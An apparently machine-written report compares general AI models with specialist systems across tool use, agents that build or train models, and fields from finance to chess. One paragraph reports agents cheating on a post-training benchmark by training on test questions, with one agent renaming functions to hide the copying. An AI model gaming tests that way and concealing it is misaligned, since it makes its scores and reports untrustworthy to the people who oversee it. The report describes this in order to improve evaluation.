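The order that Shah and Ngo predicted has held in translation, where general models overtook dedicated systems on quality. Ngo's point about shared abilities has held up best. Translating, summarising and programming all draw on knowledge of language and the world, and training one model that has this knowledge proved efficient. The prediction about interfaces has held up less well so far, because general models exchange ordinary text and code with other programs, and people can read both.

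Drexler was wrong to expect that separately specialised systems would provide most of this breadth. Whether he was right that services would come before general agents depends on what counts as an agent. Current general models can work on a task for days, but unlike the agents in his report, they don't continually rewrite themselves to pursue open-ended goals. He was right that broad systems would coordinate narrower ones. General models now routinely run search engines, calculators and other specialised software.

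### How a general system uses a specialist

A general system uses another program through a tool call. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a program called a scaffold connects the language model to its tools. The scaffold gives the model its current context, which is all the text it has to work with, and looks for tool calls in the model's output. It runs those calls, adds the results to the context, and lets the model continue.

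Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Its tool is a proof checker, a specialist program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows by fixed rules. The process might go as follows:

1. The scaffold puts the problem in the model's context, with a description of the checker, the input it needs and the result it returns.
2. The model writes the two numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and states that their sum is even, but omits the step in between. It puts this proof in a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names the checker and supplies its input.
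3. The scaffold recognises the format and runs the checker. The language model does nothing while the checker works.
4. The checker rejects the proof and returns the line that failed, along with what remains to be proved.
5. The scaffold adds this message to the context. The model writes a new version, which includes the step 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), and calls the checker again.
6. The checker accepts the proof. The model then writes its answer without calling a tool, and the loop ends.

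The model doesn't have to check proofs as well as the checker does. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being correct, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct proof, and the checker will identify it. Without the checker, someone would have to find a correct proof among about 57 wrong ones. General models have written long computer-checked proofs with this kind of help. However, the checker tests only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it receives. If the model translates the problem into formal language incorrectly, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

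The same loop can run for hours. In an example from Rank and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a small model to write code. The first full training run was 38% complete when it reached its time limit after nearly six hours. Opus cut the training data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000 and tried again. After 104 turns and more than nine hours, the small model's score on a coding test had risen from 0% to 37.3%. Using Opus cost $4.62.

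### Replacing the person who uses the specialist

A general system can replace the person who uses a specialist system, even if it is always worse than the specialist system at that system's own task. Suppose a laboratory employs someone to run AlphaFold, decide which proteins to study, notice results that look wrong and explain what the results mean. A general system may be very bad at predicting protein structures by itself, but it can run AlphaFold and get the same predictions. The laboratory therefore only has to compare how well the person and the general system do the rest of the job.

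Let *c*(H) be the cost of having a person handle one case and *e*(H) the person's error rate. For the general system, call these *c*(G) and *e*(G). If each error costs *L* and the tool costs the same either way, the general system is the better choice when

*c*(G) + *e*(G) × *L* < *c*(H) + *e*(H) × *L*.

Suppose a person costs $50 a case and makes mistakes in 2% of cases, while the general system costs $1 a case and makes mistakes in 10%. Including the cost of mistakes, the general system is cheaper if each mistake costs less than about $612. This calculation doesn't include the general system's own ability to predict protein structures.

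A field can have two thresholds, one for general AI to surpass the specialist system and another for it to surpass the person using that system. The second may be much lower, so general AI could have large effects in a field even if it never overtakes the specialist system. A better specialist system could even bring those effects sooner, if it leaves fewer mistakes for its user to catch.

The argument doesn't apply where the specialist system has no human operator, as with a spam filter or a driverless car. It is also weaker where the user's job involves handling equipment, or where recognising a bad result takes the same expertise as producing a good one. A general system that knows little about proteins might accept an absurd structure. People have this problem too, since few chess players can tell when Stockfish has made a mistake. But colleagues in a laboratory may catch one person's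 error, whereas copies of one general system are likely to make the same error.

### Agents that write specialist programs

When no suitable specialist exists, a general system can try to build one, much like Drexler's service of developing services. OpenAI's MLE-bench tests this ability with 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best prediction program for a given dataset. A winning program is a specialist that is usually of little use for other tasks.

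According to *MLEvolve* (2026), engineers chose the 75 competitions from 586 candidates. An experienced engineer could solve 22 of them in under two hours and 38 in two to ten hours, but would need more than ten hours for the other 15. An AI agent gets the original description and data and has 24 hours to submit an entry. The benchmark compares the agent's score with those of the people who entered the original competition and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. In a competition with 100 to 249 teams, for example, an entry must place in the top ten to win gold.

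In October 2025, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported a medal rate of 43.56% and a gold medal rate of 22.67%. In August 2026, *ScienceFlow* (2026) reported winning a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%. The two medal rates measure different things, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of progress. Since one medal in three runs was enough for a competition to count towards the 72%, the average medal rate per run could be anywhere from 24% to 72%.

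Medals are also a crude measure. In the *MLE-World* (2026) experiments, one task accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals, and twelve tasks produced none. One method won gold twice as often as another (11.8% versus 5.9%) but submitted fewer valid entries and ranked about ten percentile points lower on average. The human competitors also had only the tools available at the time. Still, a medal means that a general system built a specialist system that would have beaten most of those people built for that competition.

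AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses a similar approach to search for algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. Rank and colleagues cite it as evidence that this method can produce genuine discoveries. They contrast it with results on AlgoTune, a benchmark on which language models made numerical programs moderately faster without inventing new algorithms. The approach needs an automatic test, so it suits tasks with measurable results, where specialist systems also tend to do well.

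### Agents that train specialist models

Rank and colleagues' benchmark, PostTrainBench, tests how well agents can train other language models. A base model can continue text but is poor at following instructions, and post-training is the further training that makes it useful. An agent gets one of four small base models, one of seven tests to improve on, access to the web, and ten hours on a single powerful chip. It has to find its own data and write its own training program.

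The overall score averages results over the 28 combinations of model and test. It gives more weight to tests on which the official post-trained models improved least over the base models. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, give more recent results from a revised version of the benchmark:

| Who trained the model | Average score | Source |
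|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
| Nobody, but the prompt includes a few worked examples | 18.1 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | Gao and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | Gao and colleagues |
| The companies that released the models | 51.1 | Rank and colleagues |

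The conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives a best score of 27.9%, between those of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

Base models often fail because they give a correct answer in the wrong format. A few worked examples in the prompt raise the score to 18.1 without any training, so the early agents may have done little more than fix the format. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could get to about 30% this way and would need better methods to go further. Opus 4.8 had only just reached that point.

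The agents trained each model for a single test, but the companies' general-purpose models still scored much higher on average, probably because the companies used thousands of hours of chip time instead of ten. As with the capacity argument, concentrating on one task doesn't make up for having much less compute.

The agents did win in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the small model Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling (writing correct tool calls), compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent-trained version of SmolLM3-3B, another small model, also beat the official version on the same test, by 91% to 84%. Function calling suits a specialist because it has a strict format and clear right answers.

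Cheating makes these results harder to interpret. In some of its runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on questions from the function-calling test. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original study, was flagged 12 times in 84 runs for using test material, and in one case it renamed functions in a way that hid the copying. Runs that the judge catches receive the base model's score, but the judge may miss some. A company that lets an agent build a specialist therefore needs a test that the agent can't see.

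Based on Rank and colleagues' figures, one attempt to build a specialist this way with Opus 4.6 costs less than $60, including chip time. If a $60 attempt produced a good enough version of the specialist in the earlier break-even example, it would pay for itself in fewer than 7,000 calls instead of 222 million. The main costs would then be testing the specialist and keeping it running.

Gao and colleagues trained a specialist in training other models. They converted published research into 281 practice tasks, had frontier models attempt them, and kept the best records of their work. They then fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on these records. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above the 27.8 that GPT-5.5 scored under the same conditions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model, scored higher, at 36.4. The fine-tuned model did particularly poorly on competition mathematics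 and creative writing, for which its training records contained few useful examples. Gao and colleagues did not have it train its own successor.

Agents now seem to be limited more by their choice of what to try than by their ability to run experiments. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyses 1,338 attempts, averaging nearly four training runs each. The agents could reliably prepare data, train a model and submit it, and they improved on the base model on every benchmark. The paper concludes that these steps are not the main constraint.

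Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Athanor* that agents tried too few different ideas. They asked a team of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents to train one small model to do well on six tests at once, a harder job than the one in PostTrainBench. Within an hour, all four agents were building on the same public data. The agents noticed problems with the data's format and difficulty, but rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

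Even so, the agents raised the model's average score from 15.9 to 67.3 in 104 hours, compared with 66.5 for the official version from Alibaba's Qwen team. On a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about, their model scored 48.2 and the official version scored 47.9. These leads are too small to be a clear win, and the agents' model was slightly behind in measurements made during the project. But the agents matched Alibaba's general version of the model for about $12,000.

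Each agent had eight chips, and the team had over 3,300 chip-hours in total, compared with ten chip-hours for each PostTrainBench task. The agents couldn't consult a stronger model, but stronger models had generated much of the public data they used. General agents can therefore build both specialist systems and small general models, but they still depend on the output of larger general models.

### When a general model counts as a specialist

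A general model with a long manual on tax law in its context may behave like a tax specialist. It is still a general system under the definitions used here, because nobody built or trained it for tax. A user can remove the manual and use the same model to plan a holiday.

A general model may be only part of what a customer buys. The seller may also have spent months writing instructions, connecting databases and testing the result. One way to classify the whole product is by how much work it would take to move it to an unrelated task. The product is general if a new paragraph of instructions is enough, but closer to a specialist system with a general model inside if the seller would have to redo most of the work.

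The surrounding software, or scaffold, matters more for some models than for others. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 on PostTrainBench with OpenAI's scaffold but 7.7 with an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17 with either Anthropic's scaffold or the open-source one. Both companies' scaffolds are general-purpose coding tools, so a better scaffold can improve a general system without making it a specialist.

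Some models fall between general and specialist systems even without special instructions. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* describes a model that a company trained for the mix of requests from its more than 200 internal applications. The model performs a general range of tasks but is specialised for one customer. Its developers trained separate experts in skills such as following instructions and calling functions, then merged them into one model. In the company's own comparison, it scored 69.6, against 65.8 for a model about seven times larger. It now handles 116 million requests a month, half of the platform's traffic.

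### Who gets the credit when tools do the work

Suppose a general model scores 30 on a job alone and 90 with a specialist tool, while the tool alone scores 0 because it receives no instructions. Removing the tool lowers the combined score by 60 points, and removing the general model lowers it by 90. Crediting each with the drop its removal causes therefore assigns 150 points in total, although the combined score is only 90.

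The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each part adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The general model adds 30 points if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, so it gets credit for 60. The tool adds 0 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so it gets credit for 30.

A buyer can compare the available choices for a task without working out how much credit the general system and its tools each deserve. A general system that calls Stockfish to find the best move in a chess position hasn't overtaken Stockfish, because the buyer could run Stockfish directly for less. In coaching a chess player, the general system competes with a human coach, who can also use Stockfish. In a fair comparison, both sides have the same tools, and the cost of those tools is counted.

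A specialist system that a general system built is harder to classify. Once an agent has written a good prediction program, the program can run for years without the agent. A survey of software in use would count the program as a new specialist system, even though a general system did the work of the engineer who would otherwise have built it.

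## Fields in which general models have overtaken specialist systems

General models have overtaken leading specialist systems in financial text analysis, medical exam questions, translation, programming contests and olympiad mathematics. In each case, the general model did better on a test of quality. The general model was usually larger, newer or both, so these results show which system was better at the time but not how much specialising had helped.

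### Finance

The financial data company Bloomberg announced its language model BloombergGPT in March 2023. The model has 50 billion parameters, and Bloomberg trained it on more than 700 billion tokens from its own archive of financial documents and from public text. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks earlier.

Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared the two, along with small models trained for one task each. The scores below are out of 100. The last row gives accuracy, and the others give F1, which combines the share of the right items a system finds with the share of its answers that are right.

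| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive or negative | 51.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Judging the attitude towards one aspect of a story | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about company reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

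GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. The comparison was not exact, because Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper. Their headline test had six categories and Bloomberg's had nine, so the small difference on that task means little. But such differences in testing can't explain GPT-4's 33-point lead on the company reports. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 won because it is larger.

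BloombergGPT's financial training did help it beat general models of the previous generation. BLOOM, a general model more than three times the size of BloombergGPT, scored 53.1 on the second task and 36.3 on the company reports, well below BloombergGPT on both. The exception was finding names, where GPT-NeoX, an older general model, equalled BloombergGPT.

General models took longer to overtake the small specialist models, and passed them on multi-step questions while still behind on routine labelling. The best system for finding names was a conditional random field, an old statistical method for labelling words in a sequence. It scored 82.7 after training on similar agreements, but only 17.2 after training on general text. GPT-4 did best against the small models on tasks that needed reasoning. On another set of questions about company reports, even the weaker ChatGPT beat the specialist,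 by 32% to 23%, when the answer took more than two steps of calculation.

### Medical questions

In spring 2023, Google introduced Med-PaLM 2, a version of its general model PaLM 2 fine-tuned for medicine. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five worked examples in its prompt.

In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing the model (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*). Their method, Medprompt, first has GPT-4 answer a set of training questions and write out its reasoning, which is kept only where the answer is correct. For each new question, a program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the answer options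 in a different order each time, and Medprompt uses the most common answer.

The only part of Medprompt specific to medicine is its training questions. It raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 points on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, and by 7.1 points on the medical tests. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own worked reasoning in the prompt, compared with 83.8% with reasoning that clinicians wrote for Med-PaLM 2.

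Nori and colleagues report that GPT-4 got the best result on all nine medical tests they used, but it clearly beat Med-PaLM 2 on only seven. The two systems tied on one test, and on another GPT-4 led by 82.0% to 81.8%, a difference of one question out of 500.

The comparison favoured Med-PaLM 2 in some ways. Google had fine-tuned it on parts of the same benchmarks and reported the best of several prompting methods for each test. One of those methods called the model 44 times per question, while Medprompt made five calls. But Nori and colleagues worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and could try many prompts before choosing one. To check that they had not simply fitted the prompt to the test, they set aside a fifth of the questions until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on these and 90.6% on the rest.

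The result comes from multiple-choice exams. Nori and colleagues warn that such exams don't capture the range of what doctors do, and that a high score doesn't show that a model would be useful in a clinic.

### Translation

The titles of the yearly reports from WMT, the main machine translation (MT) contest, reflect the arrival of general models. The 2023 report was subtitled "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet" (LLMs are large language models), and the 2024 report was subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". In 2024, the automatic ranking favoured a dedicated system, but human annotators mostly preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

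In 2025, a general model beat a specialist system from the Chinese company Tencent in a translation contest. Tencent's translation models had only 7 billion parameters, and The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high performing translation models* reported that they scored about 4.7% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading general model. Tencent's contest entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, also came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. But *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) found that it did considerably worse than the top systems when professional annotators marked the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs.

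The automatic measures didn't fully agree with one another. For English to Swedish, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gives two scores from metrics trained to predict translation quality and two from language models acting as judges. Tencent's specialist model led on three of the four, but GPT-4.1 scored Gemini higher, at 92.3 to 91.0. An established online translation service, an older kind of specialist, came below Gemini, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and several other general models in the same ranking, even though most of the measures put Tencent's specialist first.

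WMT offers one of the fairer comparisons because it collects new texts each year, chooses hard ones where it can, and has people judge the results. The main imbalance is that Tencent's model is far smaller than the leading general models. In the category for entries that kept to limits on training data and model weights, it was among the winners in ten language pairs.

By 2026, most of the remaining specialists were adapted general models, like Cohere's. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter translator built from the general model Qwen3 is comparable in quality to leading proprietary systems. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that a 46-language translator built from Gemma 3 is competitive with both Google Translate and Gemini 3 Pro. Given what happened in 2024 and 2025, such claims need support from human judgements.

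Other entrants used general models with more computation for each translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model produced a series of candidate translations, each refining the last. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs and voted for the best. Almost no entrants still used the older methods. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists one entry based on dictionaries and translation rules, for a language pair that includes a Sámi language.

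Specialist systems can still beat general models on narrower translation tasks. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* describes a contest to correct English–Turkish translations of scientific texts so that they use the terms in a glossary. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2, although both were well behind human experts at using the glossary's terms.

### Programming contests

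Programming has the clearest record, because OpenAI built both the specialist system and the general model that overtook it. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, had six problems in 2024, worth 600 points in total. Contestants could submit up to 50 programs for each problem.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI turned o1, a general reasoning model, into a specialist called o1-ioi. Engineers gave o1 extra training on hard programming problems and then designed a strategy for the contest:

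1. Split each problem into the parts that the judges score separately.
2. Have the model write 10,000 programs for each part.
3. Run the programs on 256 test inputs that the model has also written, and group programs that give identical outputs.
4. Score the groups, using a learned measure of quality and the results of the tests.
5. Submit the best programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest part, until the 50 submissions run out.

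Under contest conditions, o1-ioi scored 213 points and placed in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 points on average, so the selection strategy added almost 60 points.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, its next general reasoning model, with hardly any hand-designed strategy. The model wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. It scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. o3 also used some of the engineers' earlier ideas without anyone building them in. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and use it to check the answers of a faster one.

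The same paper gives ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| The same, with the full strategy (o1-ioi) | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

On a standard rating scale of this kind, a contestant who leads another by *D* points should finish ahead with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)). The general o3 led the specialist by 510 points, so it should finish ahead about 95% of the time.

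OpenAI tested o3 after the contest instead of during it, but the model's training data ended before the contest, and OpenAI searched that data for the problems. A greater imbalance between o3 and o1-ioi is that o3 is a later model with much more training. OpenAI did not report what o3 would score with the full o1-ioi strategy.

OpenAI entered a group of general reasoning models in the 2025 contest instead of building a specialist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). It used another model and a simple rule to choose among their answers. The system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants.

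Teams with weaker models still needed more elaborate strategies. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems by generating many solutions with gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model, and selecting among them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a gold-medal score of 439.28 on the same contest, with up to 50 rounds of generating, selecting and submitting solutions for each part of a problem.

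Developers still train models specifically for these contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes one such effort, which included a live entry at the 2026 IOI, and cautions that its findings may not apply outside competitive programming. The effort needed a great deal of computation. Specialised training can evidently still bring a cheaper model up to a standard that the best general models reach without it.

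### Olympiad mathematics

In July 2024, the strongest AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad came from two specialist systems built by Google DeepMind. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in the formal language of a proof checker, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved only geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

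A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's limit of four and a half hours a day. The Decoder reports that OpenAI entered the same model, unmodified, in the 2025 programming olympiad a few weeks later, and that it did best of the models OpenAI entered. This is good evidence that the model was general, at least across mathematics and programming. Google's entry was a version of its general model Gemini, but Google had given it good solutions to learn from and some hints on approaching olympiad problems.

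The scores come from different years and different problems, so the seven-point gain is only a rough measure. A computer had also checked every step of the specialists' proofs, an advantage the score doesn't reflect. Still, the general models needed less help from people and far less time.

AI systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, and in October and November 2026 they proved long-standing conjectures in research mathematics. These results are weaker evidence about generality than the 2025 result, because a correct proof looks the same whether it comes from a general model or from one trained mainly for mathematics. Such a result counts as a general system overtaking specialist ones only if there is evidence that the same model also did well at something else, such as OpenAI's second gold medal.

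### Medical images

Specialist systems have lost less ground in medical imaging. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models that handle both images and text. The 12 datasets included chest X-rays, tissue slides, skin photographs and eye scans. Most of the medical models had a general counterpart from the same family. Google's MedGemma, for example, is a medical version of Gemma 3.

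In one set of tests, the models diagnosed a disease from an image. In the other, they answered questions about images. The average differences, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of model as released | Medical ahead by 4 | Medical ahead by 7 |
| General models adapted with local data, medical models as released | General ahead by 18 | General ahead by 9 |
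| Both adapted, on image types unfamiliar to the medical models | General ahead by 5 | General ahead by 6 |

The 4-point and 5-point differences in diagnosis are small enough to be due to chance. Without adaptation, the medical models tended to do better than the general ones on the types of image they were trained on, but not reliably. On some datasets, only the best medical model beat the general ones.

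Zhong and colleagues adapted the general models only lightly. For diagnosis, they left each model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output. On chest X-rays, this raised the general models' average score from 50.4%, no better than guessing, to 84.5%, close to the best medical model's. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it.

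The second row of the table is useful to a hospital with its own labelled images, but it isn't a fair test of specialisation, since only the general models were trained on those images. The third row compares both kinds of model on equal terms, using images that favour neither. The study doesn't cover the case in which specialists should be strongest, where both kinds of model are adapted and tested on image types that were well covered in the medical models' original training.

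Model size also matters when comparing models within a family. On one set of retinal photographs, a general model called BLIP-2 scored 86.7% after adaptation, compared with 81.3% for the best adapted medical model. But BLIP-2 is six to nine times as large as the medical models in its family, and the test had only 56 images.

General models may compare better with specialist systems on medical text than on medical images. Zhong and colleagues cite a study by Vishwanath and colleagues in which leading general models outperformed specialised clinical AI tools on medical knowledge, agreement with clinicians and real questions from clinical practice.

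### Science questions

General models outscored specialist ones in the largest recent comparison in science, the opposite of the result in the imaging study's first row. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Researchers in these fields wrote the questions from published papers and their own experiments, and most of the questions depend on an image such as a spectrum, a gel or a microscope picture. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, scored highest, at 54.9%.

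With more than a thousand questions, chance accounts for only a point or two in any model's score. The choice of models in each group creates more uncertainty. All four specialists belong to one series, Intern, so the result could reflect how one developer builds its models. Many of the general models were the newest and largest on the market, and several ran in modes that let them reason for longer. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size, training or settings. They work at Alibaba, which makes several of the general models.

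One of the four, Intern-S1-Pro, counts as a specialist here and lost to broader models, but it counted as the general model when it beat ChatMultiOmics. Whether general or specialist models come out ahead therefore depends partly on which models count as general.

The test may also require something that scientific training doesn't provide. Misreading images, for example by taking the wrong value from a curve, was the most common kind of error and accounted for about a third of the typical model's mistakes, so a model could know a lot of chemistry and still do badly.

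Even so, the gap is evidence that scientific training alone is not enough to put a model ahead in science. One of the specialists, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%, ahead of several middling general models but far behind the leaders. A laboratory choosing a model for such questions in 2026 would have done better with a leading general model.

### What makes these comparisons misleading

The most common problem is that the specialist comes from an older base model. Let *G*₁ be the score of the general model from which developers built a specialist, *S*₁ the specialist's score, and *G*₂ the score of the newer general model that beats it. Then

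*G*₂ − *S*₁ = (*G*₂ − *G*₁) − (*S*₁ − *G*₁).

A general model's lead over an earlier specialist system equals the progress in general models minus the gain from specialising. For OpenAI's programming systems, general progress from o1 to o3 added 1,051 rating points, and specialising o1 added 541, so o3 was 510 points ahead of the specialised o1. The 510-point lead alone doesn't show that specialising had greatly improved o1.

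Most comparisons don't report *G*₁. Med-PaLM 2 was built from PaLM 2 but compared with GPT-4, so part of the gap comes from differences between Google's and OpenAI's general models. BloombergGPT had no general version.

Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. Developers train general models on much of the public internet, and a newer model has had more chances to meet an old test. Suppose a fraction *f* of the questions leaked and the model gets all of those right. If its measured accuracy is *m*, its accuracy on the other questions is

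(*m* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. About 27% of the questions would have to have leaked into GPT-4's training data for its true accuracy to be no better than Med-PaLM 2's. Nori and colleagues tested for memorisation and found no sign of it, although such tests can't rule it out. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that GPT-4 did about as well on exam questions behind a paywall. A leak that large therefore seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the lead.

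Leakage can inflate specialist models' scores too. Zhong and colleagues did not use the official test images when adapting models, but they could not rule out that either kind of model had already been trained on them. The yearly contests in translation, programming and mathematics are better evidence because their questions are new.

General and specialist systems can also differ in how much computation they use to answer a question, though the general system didn't always use more. Medprompt made five model calls where Med-PaLM 2's method could make 44, and o3 wrote about a tenth as many programs for a whole problem as o1-ioi wrote for each part of a problem.

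### The same model with and without specialisation

A fair test of specialisation compares a base model with a specialised copy of it when both have the same tools, data and computation at the time of use. Few published comparisons come close to meeting these conditions.

The best of these comparisons is between o1 and o1-ioi. The extra training alone raised the rating by 134 points, from 1673 to 1807. The engineers' strategy then added 407 points, 285 of them from rejecting programs that failed the public tests. Most of the specialist's advantage therefore came from the software around the model and the computation it used. The strategy would probably have helped the ordinary o1 too, but OpenAI didn't report that combination.

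The imaging study's first row compares medical models with general ones from the same families, so it is another approximate test of the effect of specialisation. Specialisation added about 7 points on questions about images and perhaps 4 in diagnosis. On unfamiliar image types, the medical training seems to have slightly reduced performance. The models aren't exactly matched, since MedSigLIP, for instance, is over four times the size of SigLIP, the general model it is paired with.

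In these tests, specialising a model usually makes it better at its own task. The general models in this section won mainly because they used newer, better base models that no one had yet specialised. The reason doesn't matter to a buyer, who has to choose among the systems that exist. But a specialist can regain the lead if its developer starts again from the newer model, as the translation companies now do.

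If specialising adds *d* points and general models gain *r* points a year, a specialist stays ahead of new general models for about *d*/*r* years. The programming paper appeared five months after OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1. If general models gained 1,051 points steadily over those five months, the 541 points from specialising gave a lead of about two and a half months.

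### How long specialists kept their lead

The table gives the time from each specialist's appearance to the first clear result in which a general model beat it. Where the general model was already available, the specialist never had a lead. AlphaCode 2, a programming system from Google DeepMind, wrote up to a million programs for each problem and chose ten to submit. Its percentile and o1's come from different contests, so that row is approximate.

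Translation is the outlier, but for most of those eight years no general model could translate well. Once capable general models existed, none of these specialists stayed ahead for more than about a year. The table includes only specialists that have been overtaken, so it can't show how long a typical specialist lasts.

| Field | Specialist | General model that passed it | Result (specialist against general) | Length of lead |
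|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | BloombergGPT, March 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 43.4% against 76.5% on company reports | None |
| Medical questions | Med-PaLM 2, spring 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt, November 2023 | 86.5% against 90.2% on MedQA | About 6 months |
| Translation | Google's neural translation service, 2016, and its rivals | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | General model a winner in 9 of 11 language pairs | About 8 years |
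| Translation | Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | General model won in 14 language pairs | None |
| Programming | AlphaCode 2, December 2023 | o1, September 2024 | 85th against 89th percentile on Codeforces | About 9 months |
| Programming | o1-ioi, September 2024 | o3, results published February 2025 | 213 against 396 points on the 2024 olympiad | At most 5 months |
| Mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | General models from OpenAI and Google, July 2025 | 28 against 35 points, in different years | About 12 months |

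## Fields in which specialist systems remain ahead

General models without tools are still far behind the best specialist systems at chess, protein structure prediction and numerical weather forecasting. Driving, robot control and prediction from tables of data are harder to classify, because developers in those fields increasingly start from general models or borrow their methods.

### Chess

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several language models play 32 games each, four against each of eight chess engines, and placed the results on the rating scale of the website Lichess. One of the engines was Stockfish, which could analyse only a fixed number of positions before each move.

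| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Stockfish, 10 positions per move | 1978 |

Gemini was stronger than Stockfish limited to 100 positions but much weaker than Stockfish limited to 1,000. Modern engines analyse millions of positions a second, so analysing 1,000 takes them less than a thousandth of a second. Gemini would score about 2.5% against Stockfish limited to 3,000 positions, according to the rating formula from the programming contests. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol played only 32 games each, so the gap between them could be luck, but the gap between either of them and an unrestricted Stockfish is far too large to be luck.

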